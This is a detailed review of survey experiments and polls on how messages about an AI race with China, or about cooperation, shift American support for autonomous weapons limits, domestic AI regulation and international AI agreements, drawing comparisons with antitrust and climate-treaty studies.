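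Respondents in this experiment judged whether to use an autonomous weapon against a given enemy, and the enemy's identity determined only who would be attacked. The result doesn't show that people are indifferent to rival states, because the experiment didn't test their response to a rival's weapons program. News that a rival is building the weapon changes the consequences of going without it. Both enemies were also hostile, so the study compared two kinds of threat without including a case with no threat. A state's hostility doesn't determine whether it has autonomous weapons. To separate the effects of the two, an experiment could describe the same aggressive state to everyone and tell only half of the respondents that it has autonomous weapons.

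Many earlier experiments had used terrorist targets, and Rosendorf and colleagues worried that this inflated approval. Their null result suggests that it did so little, if at all.

Information about targeting risk strongly affected respondents' choices in an earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, which surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Respondents read about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a drone with a human pilot and an autonomous drone that picked its own targets. In the control group, which had no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Among people who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing it were twice as high as in the control group. When the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake, the odds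 rose another tenfold. Applied to the control group's 7%, those ratios imply choice rates of roughly 13% and then 60%. The odds rose little further when the piloted drone was much more likely to make the mistake.

The information contradicted what respondents had believed. In a separate survey, 300 people read the same scenario without any figures, and on average they estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Correcting a belief like that can change opinions much more than saying that China is developing AI, if most people already believe it is. The question also contributed to the size of the drone effect. It was simpler than most questions about AI policy, because respondents had to choose one of two weapons for the same strike and had learned which one was safer for civilians.

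### From weapons to civilian AI

People's views of military AI are linked to their views of AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, ahead of hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents see AI as a dangerous technology that their country can't do without. Messages about an AI race are meant to prompt this reasoning, but the survey didn't test any messages, so its correlations can't show whether they would.

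In the same survey, fully autonomous lethal force was the least accepted of the six uses in every country, and the one where moral objections to machines killing people mattered most. The experiments on rivals' weapons therefore study an extreme case. A message that overcomes a taboo on autonomous weapons might not change opinions on chatbots, which face no such taboo.

Rules on civilian AI also require a different kind of restraint. A country that gives up autonomous weapons is at an obvious disadvantage if a rival builds them, but a country that requires safety tests still has AI, and any disadvantage depends on how much the tests slow its companies. Weapons also belong to governments, while most of the rules under debate would apply to private companies.

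The jump in the Gallup poll is poor evidence that Americans would give up safety rules to beat China, although it is easy to quote that way. The jump is in support for building up weapons, and the nearest civilian equivalent is support for public spending on AI research or data centers. It is uncertain whether a competitive framing would raise even that support, since the pro-nationalist article in the 2018 experiment did not raise support for investment in military AI.

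The finding on global limits has a closer civilian counterpart, an agreement between the United States and China to restrict the most powerful AI systems. The finding gives some reason to expect that news of Chinese progress would not turn people against such an agreement. But a ban on killer robots would not take away anything most voters use, while a cap on AI training might delay new medicines or better software. Respondents who care about those things could weigh the news differently.

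## Experiments on support for domestic regulation

We found no randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests how a message about China changes support for domestic AI rules. One could still be awaiting publication, since two of the studies below were published about three years or more after their fieldwork.

The best substitute for a direct test is an experiment on antitrust law (rules against monopolies and price-fixing) that tested a message about foreign competitors. Other experiments measured support for AI regulation itself, but their messages didn't mention China.

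### Near misses

The closest recent work on AI varies which country owns a technology. Zhang and Zu's 2025 conference poster, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, describes a pilot with 199 Americans. Respondents read about a technology from their own country, a friendly country or a competitor, and rated whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The poster's example is an AI product like ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

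Domestic technology averaged 3.5, compared with 2.9 for a competitor's ordinary technology and 2.6 for a competitor's advanced technology. Overall, foreign technology scored about half a standard deviation lower than domestic technology. This effect is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from rivalry, because friendly countries are ahead of competitors in the poster's averages but behind them in its regression table. The question was also about restricting someone else's AI, and a person who wants to keep DeepSeek out of American offices may have no opinion on safety tests for OpenAI.

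*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports a randomized experiment that reminded Chinese internet users of the AI competition with America or of American sanctions. The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private companies, and nationalism is the likely reason, according to the abstract. Americans might react in the same way and ask less of their own AI companies, but people can choose to share their own data and still want strict laws.

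In a non-experimental poll, America's New Majority Project found that support for limits on AI development fell from 66% to 50% after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The poll asked the same people twice and had no control group.

### One sentence about foreign companies

In *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, Brutger and Pond (2025) ran an experiment with 2,843 American adults in the summer of 2020. They expected people to judge antitrust law partly by how it affects American companies' position relative to foreign competitors, and expected nationalists to care most about this.

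The messages came from the news. In a sample of 525 newspaper articles on antitrust from 1990 to 2021, a fifth discussed its international side. Some of these described how authorities could use the law against foreign cartels, while others warned that overly strict enforcement would help countries like China. Mark Zuckerberg was also arguing at the time that breaking up Facebook would jeopardize its ability to compete with foreign firms.

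All respondents read a short definition of antitrust law. The comparison group then read that the authorities frequently enforce it against large American companies. A second group read the same sentence, plus the view that antitrust laws make America less competitive by limiting the size of its companies, "putting them at a disadvantage relative to foreign companies". A third group read instead that the laws promote competition and so make the national economy more efficient. Everyone then said whether the government should strengthen or weaken its antitrust laws, on a five-point scale.

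In the comparison group, 58.7% wanted stronger laws, versus 48.5% of those who read a single sentence about the disadvantage to American companies. That sentence lowered support by 10 percentage points, or about 0.21 standard deviations. The efficiency message had no detectable effect, so people were not simply agreeing with the last argument they had read.

If Brutger and Pond divided their sample equally among the six versions of the text, each version had about 470 readers, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 4 to 17 points. The true effect could therefore be less than half the reported figure. They did not register their predictions in advance, which gave them more freedom to choose which results to stress. But they reported predictions that failed, and the disadvantage effect was their theory's first prediction.

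Brutger and Pond's experiment can't show how much of the 10-point fall was due to rivalry with foreign companies, because every respondent who read that the law keeps American companies small also read that foreign companies benefit. Some may have disliked the effect on American companies whatever happened abroad, because they associate big companies with jobs or low prices. An experiment on AI could easily separate the two effects by telling one group that safety tests slow American companies down and giving another group the same sentence with the words "while China catches up" added.

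Brutger and Pond measured nationalism with standard questions about national superiority. They were surprised to find that the disadvantage message worked about equally well on people at all levels of nationalism. One possible explanation is that people don't need strong national feeling to worry about an employer losing business to a foreign competitor.

Reactions to another sentence depended heavily on nationalism. Some respondents read that the authorities frequently enforce antitrust law against large *foreign* companies, instead of the sentence about American ones. The average effect was small and positive, and chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. But the sentence raised support for antitrust law among strong nationalists, who were otherwise less supportive, and lowered it among people with little national feeling. Brutger and Pond suggest that less nationalistic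 respondents may dislike biased enforcement or fear retaliation against American firms abroad. Nationalism overlaps with party but is a separate trait, and party did not significantly change the effect of either sentence. A message about an AI race could likewise move groups in opposite directions while having an average effect near zero.

### From antitrust law to AI rules

For the 10-point fall to carry over to AI, several things have to be true.

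The antitrust result depends on respondents believing that the rule would slow American companies down, which is what they read in the experiment. Much of what politicians say about a race with China doesn't include that claim. Abiri quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", a statement that can support almost any policy. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she wanted to win too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The antitrust result is therefore more useful for predicting the effect of speeches that blame rules for a loss to China than of speeches that only describe the race, for which it is a poor guide.

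The rule must also burden American companies more than their rivals. People seem to assume this about antitrust law, since telling them that the authorities often enforce it against American companies did not change their answers. They may assume it about AI law as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But a law requiring safety tests for every model sold in the United States would cover Chinese models too. Pointing this out would be closer to describing enforcement against foreign companies, which raised support among strong nationalists.

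Brutger and Pond's message referred to "foreign companies" without naming a country, and few respondents mentioned China when asked what they had been thinking about. Naming China could strengthen the message by adding a military threat to a commercial one, or weaken it because people have heard the warning before. The failure of the pro-nationalist article in the 2018 experiment gives some reason to expect the weaker effect.

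Support for a rule also depends on its benefits. Stronger antitrust law offers lower prices and more choice, while AI safety tests may protect people from an accident or an attack. A message about China's AI can make those dangers more vivid, but a warning about foreign competitors doesn't make monopolies seem more dangerous. The comparison between antitrust and AI regulation is weakest on this point. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters chose stricter AI rules even when the question mentioned the possible loss of the American lead.

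*Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* measured support for AI regulation in seven countries and found it highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support did not differ by political ideology, but it was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk. The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between proposals that varied at random in the aim, type and level of regulation. The experiment included no message about a rival, so it can't show how such a message would affect support.

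When support for a policy is high, a race message has plenty of room to lower it, but the same change in opinion makes fewer people switch from yes to no because most are far from the point of switching. Suppose that 80% of Americans support safety tests and that strength of support follows a bell curve. The shift that lowered support for antitrust law from 58.7% to 48.5% would then lower support for safety tests from 80% to about 72%, a noticeable loss that still leaves a large majority in favor.

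### How far other messages move opinion on AI rules

Experiments without a China message help check these numbers. If even a vivid account of AI's dangers changes support for regulation only slightly, a large effect from a sentence about China would be surprising.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four short messages or to a control group. Two messages described AI's environmental benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and two described its environmental harms, such as electricity use that rivals that of whole countries. One message of each kind came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Respondents then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 42. Whether a message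 came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference to the ratings.

The negative messages raised support by 5.4 points and the positive ones lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Neither effect is significant in an ordinary two-sided test, though the negative one is close (p = 0.054). If the five groups were equal in size, the published p-values imply a standard deviation of roughly 48 points, so the effects are about +0.11 and −0.09 standard deviations.

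Comparing the two kinds of message directly gives a firmer result. They differ by 9.7 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is about four times the standard error on the same assumption. How people describe AI clearly can change support for regulating it, but it is uncertain how much of the change comes from the good news and how much from the bad.

The messages changed beliefs far more than they changed policy views. On a −100 to 100 scale, the negative messages lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the positive ones raised them by 21. Each change was about five times the corresponding change in support for regulation, measured on the same scale. Similarly, a race message could convince many readers that China is a serious competitor while barely changing what they want from Congress. Researchers who measured only the belief would then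 greatly overestimate the message's effect on policy views.

An experiment from May 2024 used longer texts on AI in general. Participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a control group read only a definition of AI. They then rated from 1 to 7 how important it was for the federal government to regulate the further development of AI. The article on risks raised the average rating by 0.21 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations as estimated from the reported p-value of 0.008 and the group sizes (877 readers and 1,330 people in the control group). The article on benefits had no detectable effect on this rating, but it made people more favorable to developing AI.

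The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read. The people left in the two article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than those in the control group, and such people may view regulation differently. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both went through the same filter.

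The table puts these results beside the antitrust result. The last column converts each effect to percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

| Message | Question | Effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law puts American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones | Strengthen antitrust law | −0.21 | −10 |
| AI harms the environment | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +0.11 | +6 |
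| AI helps the environment | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −0.09 (not significant) | −4 |
| AI's risks in general | Importance of federal AI regulation | +0.12 | +6 |
| AI's benefits in general | Importance of federal AI regulation | None detected | – |

Oddly, one sentence about foreign companies had nearly twice the effect of a whole article on the risks of AI. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the interval around the antitrust estimate is wide. Another likely reason is that the antitrust sentence was about what was wrong with the law, whereas the AI texts described a technology and left readers to work out what the law should be.

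Another result from Brodeur and colleagues supports this explanation. Their positive messages, which were about energy efficiency in buildings, raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15 points, more than three times their effect on support for regulation. The weapons experiments, in which the message and the question also matched, are consistent with this explanation too.

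A message that a particular safety law would let China take the lead in AI would probably lower support for that law, perhaps by 5 to 10 points. A message that China is catching up, with no mention of the law, would probably have a much smaller effect, and could even raise support by making AI sound more dangerous. These are guesses based on related subjects, and a direct test could overturn them. Such a test would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time, or roughly 4,700 in total for a race message, a cooperative message and a control group.

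### The FrameWorks messages

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), the largest published set of message tests on AI, does not compare competitive and cooperative framings. Its three survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, tested 32 short messages against control groups that read nothing. The messages covered themes such as biased data, corporate power, fairness and civil rights, and none mentioned China, competition between countries or national security. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, lists international competition in its advice as one of the narratives that make AI hard for ordinary people to navigate, but it did not test how that narrative affects their opinions.

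The experiments also don't show which of the tested messages would win the most support for AI rules. FrameWorks asked respondents about rules. In the first experiment, for example, they rated eight policies, including independent audits of training data and a federal department of AI. But FrameWorks' published graphs cover only what people understood about AI and bias. The largest change in those graphs is a rise of about 7% in agreement that biased AI causes harm.

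The experiments were too small to establish that no message changed support for regulation. The sample was split across 32 messages and three control groups, leaving about 225 people per group and a minimum detectable effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The experiments would usually have missed effects as large as those of the texts on AI's environmental harms and general risks. A few of the significant results on understanding are also likely to be false positives, because there were so many messages and several outcomes for each.

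The fieldwork ran from July 2022 to March 2023, earlier than the publication date suggests. It ended about four months after ChatGPT's release.

FrameWorks advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no consciousness, partly because this definition calmed people's fears in interviews and focus groups. Participants who had expected AI to take over began to talk about it as a technology that people control. This helps campaigners who want the public to think about biased policing software, but it could remove the reason for joint action from a cooperative framing that relies on Americans and Chinese fearing the same catastrophe.

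## Experiments on support for international agreements

Most experiments on international AI agreements vary the terms of the agreement but not how it is framed. Researchers show respondents draft agreements with different leaders, members and penalties, and measure which terms attract support. These experiments concern AI rules directly, unlike those on antitrust law, but they don't test whether a competitive or cooperative framing changes opinions. Experiments on climate treaties come closer to testing this, because researchers told Americans what China was doing and measured how they responded.

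### One pair of agreements

The usual method is the conjoint experiment. The invented pair of proposals below shows how it works, with features taken from an experiment that Gallego, Kuo and Raviv describe in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*.

| Feature | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The United States | China |
| Countries taking part | 40 of 195 | 160 of 195 |
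| Enforcement | None | Global |
| Subject | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons |

A single choice can't show why a respondent picked Agreement B. They may want broad membership enough to accept Chinese leadership, or they may care only about enforcement. But a computer draws the features at random, so over thousands of pairs, Chinese-led and American-led agreements have about the same mix of membership sizes and enforcement strengths. If, for example, respondents choose 45% of the Chinese-led agreements they see and 53% of the American-led ones, the eight-point gap measures the effect of leadership.

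Respondents have to pick one agreement from every pair, so the average share is always 50%, however much they support international agreements. The 53% therefore does not mean that 53% of people support an American-led agreement. Researchers need a separate question to measure the level of support. Gallego and colleagues also had respondents rate each proposal on a five-point scale.

A conjoint experiment of this kind measures which terms people prefer in an agreement. All respondents read the same introduction, which doesn't argue for racing or cooperating. Campaigners can therefore use the results to decide which terms to propose, but not how to argue for them. To test a message, researchers would have to show it to a randomly selected group of respondents before they made their choices.

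### Leaders, members and penalties

Gallego and colleagues surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Each proposed agreement would be led by the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together, and would include between 40 and 160 countries. Enforcement would be global, multilateral, domestic or absent, and the agreement would cover either AI risk in general or one of five specific issues. These options combine into 480 possible agreements.

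Respondents cared most about broad membership. They also favored some form of enforcement, and in all six countries they preferred the UN as leader. Gallego and colleagues had expected that people might see the United States and China as self-serving or polarizing. They were less sure how people would view enforcement, which can make an agreement more effective but reduces national sovereignty.

These results don't show how China's membership affects support, because respondents had no way of knowing whether an agreement with 160 members included China. One missing country may not matter much in a treaty on user data, but China's absence from a treaty that caps the training of the most powerful AI systems would matter more than the absence of a hundred countries with no such systems.

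When Gallego and colleagues asked people about their worries, autonomous weapons and lost jobs came up most. Yet in the conjoint experiment, agreements on user data won more support than agreements on either. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy. If so, a cooperative message has to make a danger vivid and also convince readers that an agreement would reduce it.

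### National or international rules

Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. It had 14,239 respondents, about 2,000 of them American. Respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether they came from government authorities or technology firms, and whether they applied at the national or international level.

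The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal when it had the first option instead of the second.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
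| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +5.4 |

These gaps are smaller than they would be in a head-to-head vote, because the aim couldn't affect the choice in the roughly 43% of pairs where both proposals had the same aim. Among Americans, the whole 16.8-point gap comes from the other 57% of pairs. The gap within those pairs is therefore 16.8 / 0.57, or about 29 points, which means Americans chose safety about 65% of the time and innovation about 35%.

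Americans had little or no average preference between national and international rules (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.7 points). They evaluated more than 36,000 proposals, so this null result is much more informative than most in this field. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international ones.

Individual Americans may still have preferences despite the even split. If some favor international rules and others national ones, the average could be near zero. Across the seven countries, people who wanted their country to work with others even at some cost to its sovereignty preferred international AI rules, while people who didn't want this had essentially no preference.

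Respondents were also told little about what international rules would involve. The introduction described them only as "rules agreed internationally by many countries", as opposed to rules each country sets for itself. It did not mention China or say whether rivals would comply. An American who chose the national proposal was therefore not rejecting a deal with China, and may have supported both proposals. Across the whole sample, even the less popular options received average ratings on the favorable side of the scale.

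Lundgren and Tallberg note that the two countries that resisted international rules, the United States and China, are the two leading AI powers. They compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. The competitive framing relies on the same reasoning, that a country in the lead has more to lose from a common limit. But the United States and China are also both large and militarily powerful, and a comparison of seven countries can't separate the effects of size and military power from those of their position in AI.

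Another result suggests that a frightening message could increase demand for safety rules at home without adding much support for a treaty. People who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. People who worried about AI were, if anything, slightly less internationalist in general (the correlation was −0.09). Similarly, neither warning in the 2018 experiment detectably raised support for cooperation with China. However, people who already see AI as risky may differ in many ways from people whom a message has just alarmed.

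Views on this question also seem easy to shift. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents the three topics in random order, and their estimates imply that the preference for international rules grew from about two percentage points in the first block to about five in the last, without anyone presenting an argument. The most likely reason is that respondents were forming their opinions as they answered, so a message could influence them.

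### Trust in the rival

Surveys of trust suggest why Americans might object to an agreement that China leads. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents rated how much they trusted various governments and organizations to lead global AI governance, according to *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the summary of a talk on the same research. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

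Whoever writes an agreement helps decide which systems it covers, what counts as a violation and who does the inspections. Someone who distrusts China will expect a Chinese-written agreement to favor Chinese companies, regardless of its terms. UN leadership avoids some of this suspicion on both sides, which may partly explain its appeal in the experiment by Gallego and colleagues.

Americans who distrust China can reject its leadership of an agreement and still insist on its participation, because anyone who thinks China will build dangerous AI if nobody stops it has a strong reason to want it bound by the rules. A poll that simply mentions "an agreement with China" doesn't separate views on leadership from views on participation.

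Li also found that people who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation trusted nearly everyone more, including the rival. Li suggests that narratives about shared benefits and collaboration "may help bridge trust gaps", but did not test any such narrative. Optimistic people may just be more trusting, in which case telling a pessimist about AI's benefits would not make them trust Beijing. The suggestion also concerns shared benefits, whereas most cooperative messages in the American debate are about shared danger. If optimism does build trust, a speaker who argues for a deal by warning of catastrophe could make people less optimistic about AI and therefore less trusting of the rival.

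### Two climate results that seem to disagree

Researchers have not yet run a large experiment on whether Americans would support joining an AI agreement after hearing that China had accepted or refused it, but they have done so for climate treaties. In *Effect of reciprocity on public opinion of international climate treaties*, Stroik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) asked college students and other adults in the United States and China whether their own country should sign a treaty committing it to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Some respondents learned that the other country would sign, some that it would not, and some heard nothing about its decision.

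News of a refusal lowered support among students and other adults in both countries. News of an acceptance had less effect. It raised support among American adults but made no noticeable difference to American students, and it may have lowered support among Chinese respondents, though that result was not statistically significant. A cooperative message that highlights China's willingness could therefore win over some Americans, but a competitive message that highlights China's refusal would lower support more reliably.

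Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. In late 2016 they surveyed 3,007 Americans and 3,000 Chinese, and gave all but a control group true information about coal consumption in their own country or elsewhere. One group of Americans, for example, learned that China's consumption had increased. All respondents then compared pairs of climate agreements that varied in cost, legal force, membership and other features, and chose one from each pair.

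Chinese respondents' choices hardly changed. Americans' choices changed a little, often in favor of a stricter treaty. After reading about China's coal, they were more supportive of including China and giving the agreement a formal legal basis. News that Britain was burning more coal lowered the chance that people would choose the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but they still chose it more than 75% of the time. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer treat this as a minor loss. The agreement did remain popular, but a 12-point fall is not small by the standards of survey experiments. The sentence about foreign competitors lowered support for antitrust law by 10 points.

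Most of the disagreement between the two studies could come from what they measured. Stroik and colleagues asked people whether to sign a treaty, while Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer asked them which of two treaties they preferred. Suppose news about Chinese coal put Americans off every climate treaty by the same amount. Respondents would still have to choose one treaty from each pair, so the results would look as if nobody had changed their mind. An experiment of this type can show that people's views on what a treaty should contain are stable, but not that they want a treaty as much as before.

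The news also differed. It makes sense for people to lose interest in a treaty when they hear that a country will not sign, because the treaty will then do less. It also makes sense for them to ask for stricter terms when they hear that a country has increased its coal consumption, because a treaty that includes that country might reverse the increase.

### When other countries' efforts matter

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested the idea that people care about other countries' participation because it makes a policy more likely to work. They surveyed 6,000 adults in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. About 53% supported a carbon tax if their own country introduced it alone, and 59% if other major economies introduced one too.

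The researchers also told some respondents what experts expected the policy to achieve. Among people who read that it would prevent only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change, other countries' participation barely increased support. Among people who read that it would prevent most of them, participation raised support from 57% to 62%.

The first of these results suggests that participation matters because it makes success more likely. The second suggests that this isn't the only reason, because even people who already expected the tax to work cared who else adopted it. Fairness may explain the rest of the effect, since respondents also thought that joint action would spread the costs more fairly. The evidence for the role of effectiveness also fell just short of statistical significance.

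In a second experiment, which included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues varied the cost of climate policy to households at home and abroad. Very high costs at home reduced support by 25 percentage points when other countries paid very little, and still reduced it by 21 points when they paid a lot. Respondents especially favored policies that cost both sides exactly the same. For an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent would be an identical cap on both countries' systems.

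Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer have since qualified their conclusion. In *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), they found that Americans and Chinese supported further action at home after learning that other countries had cut their emissions. When people learned that other countries had increased emissions, they did not always want their own country to do the same. Their reaction depended on which country it was and on what their own country had done before.

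Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than either of the 2019 studies would alone. A rival's conduct affects support for climate policy, but the effect is usually modest and depends on whether the news makes a joint effort look more or less likely to succeed. News that China has broken a promise on AI should therefore reduce support for an agreement more than a message that only describes China as an AI competitor, because the broken promise is evidence about whether China would keep an agreement.

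International agreements can also affect support for rules at home. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reports experiments in the United States in which support for emissions controls was much higher in scenarios where the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each member sets its own non-binding goals. If the same is true of AI rules, an agreement with China could make American safety rules more popular, partly because opponents could no longer say that only American companies had to slow down.

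However, rivalry probably matters more for AI than for climate. American emissions cuts slow global warming a little and clean the air at home even if China keeps burning coal. But if China ignores a cap on AI training, American restraint could leave the world no safer and give China the lead. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer consider reciprocity less important in climate policy than in trade and security, and AI has a good deal in common with both of those. A Chinese refusal might therefore hurt an AI agreement more than a climate treaty, and a credible Chinese acceptance might help it more.

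Respondents would probably also react differently to a refusal than to an ordinary race message. In the weapons experiments, news that other countries were building autonomous weapons had no detectable effect on support for global limits. Those respondents could still imagine a limit that everyone obeyed, which is harder after reading that China has refused one.

The missing AI experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would describe one agreement, such as a shared cap on AI training, to three groups. They would tell one group that China had accepted it, tell another that China had refused it, and tell a control group nothing about China's position. All three groups would then say whether the United States should join. To detect a six-point change, as in the European carbon tax experiment, the researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group.

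### Three pilots with about 20 people per group

A few people have tried to test messages about international AI cooperation directly, but only on a very small scale. The LessWrong pilot, with 42 participants, measured predictions of cooperation rather than support for it. Of those who read its crisis scenario, 38% authorized a military strike on China.

Two other pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured support for international cooperation. In the first, some participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Most concluded they would trust no one. In the second, some participants imagined being president after a Chinese AI breakthrough and had to decide whether to order a preemptive strike. Neither exercise significantly changed support.

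The three pilots were too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. With 20 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.89 standard deviations. The effect in the 2018 experiment was about 0.15 standard deviations. A pilot of this size would detect such an effect only about 8% of the time, barely above the false positive rate. Reliable detection would take about 700 people per group. The pilots' results therefore don't contradict each other, and the two null results are compatible with effects large enough to matter in politics.

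Participants in the two American pilots also had little room to become more cooperative. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was above 6. If the standard deviation was 1.2 points, an effect of 0.89 standard deviations would raise the average by 1.1 points, past the top of the scale. The statement is also easy to agree with, since few people would want one country to have sole control of anything so powerful. Participants might have been more divided over a treaty that allowed Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

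They also preferred a joint international project to a competitive race, with averages between 5.6 and 6.1. Support for cooperation was weaker in 2018, when about half of Americans agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, but that statement named China and mentioned a drawback of cooperating. The pilots' statement did neither, and it described the alternative as a "competitive race," which is not neutral wording.

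## Polls that ask people to choose between safety and a lead over China

Because experiments are so scarce, people arguing about whether race messages work usually cite polls instead. The polls they favor include a trade-off question, which makes respondents choose between two goods, such as safety rules and a lead over China. Such a question looks like a test of framing because respondents who choose the rules have just read the race message that rules could make America lose its lead.

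But everyone in the poll reads the same words, so the poll can't show whether mentioning China changes their answers. Suppose 60% choose the rules. If 75% would have chosen them with no mention of China, the race message has a large effect, and if 60% would have, it has none. The poll does show how people answer a choice written by a pollster, which is worth knowing if politicians offer voters the same choice.

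### The polls of 2026

In a Politico poll published in September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized these findings but did not give the wording of the questions or a percentage for either party.

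A poll with one wording can't support the causal claim in Goddard's headline. Trump voters may oppose a slowdown because they fear China, or they may have taken both opinions from Trump. Democrats and Republicans also differ when the question doesn't mention China. In the week Politico published its results, CBS News asked 2,051 adults what American companies should do about the speed of AI research. According to Hendrix, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop. Some respondents may have thought of China unprompted, since Trump had cited it days earlier in arguing against a slowdown.

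Pew Research Center asked about American leadership in AI without asking people to weigh it against rules. In its June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

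In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults to rate the importance of several goals for AI policy. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the parties agreed on human control but differed on competition. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so this ranking doesn't depend on which goals a pollster chose to set against each other.

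The polling firm Change Research asked about the trade-off directly in its April survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz gives no percentages, but says that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. That is a weaker claim than the firm made about its March 2025 survey, when it reported majorities for strict rules in both parties. The difference could come from the mention of China, a change in Republicans' views, or Swartz's phrasing.

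### Wordings side by side

In the best-known version of the question, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 whether the top priority for American AI policy should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Careful development was chosen by 80% and rapid advancement by 19%. Fox rotated the two answers so that neither gained from always coming first, but every respondent saw both, in the same words. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution in every group, though Republicans favored speed more than Democrats did.

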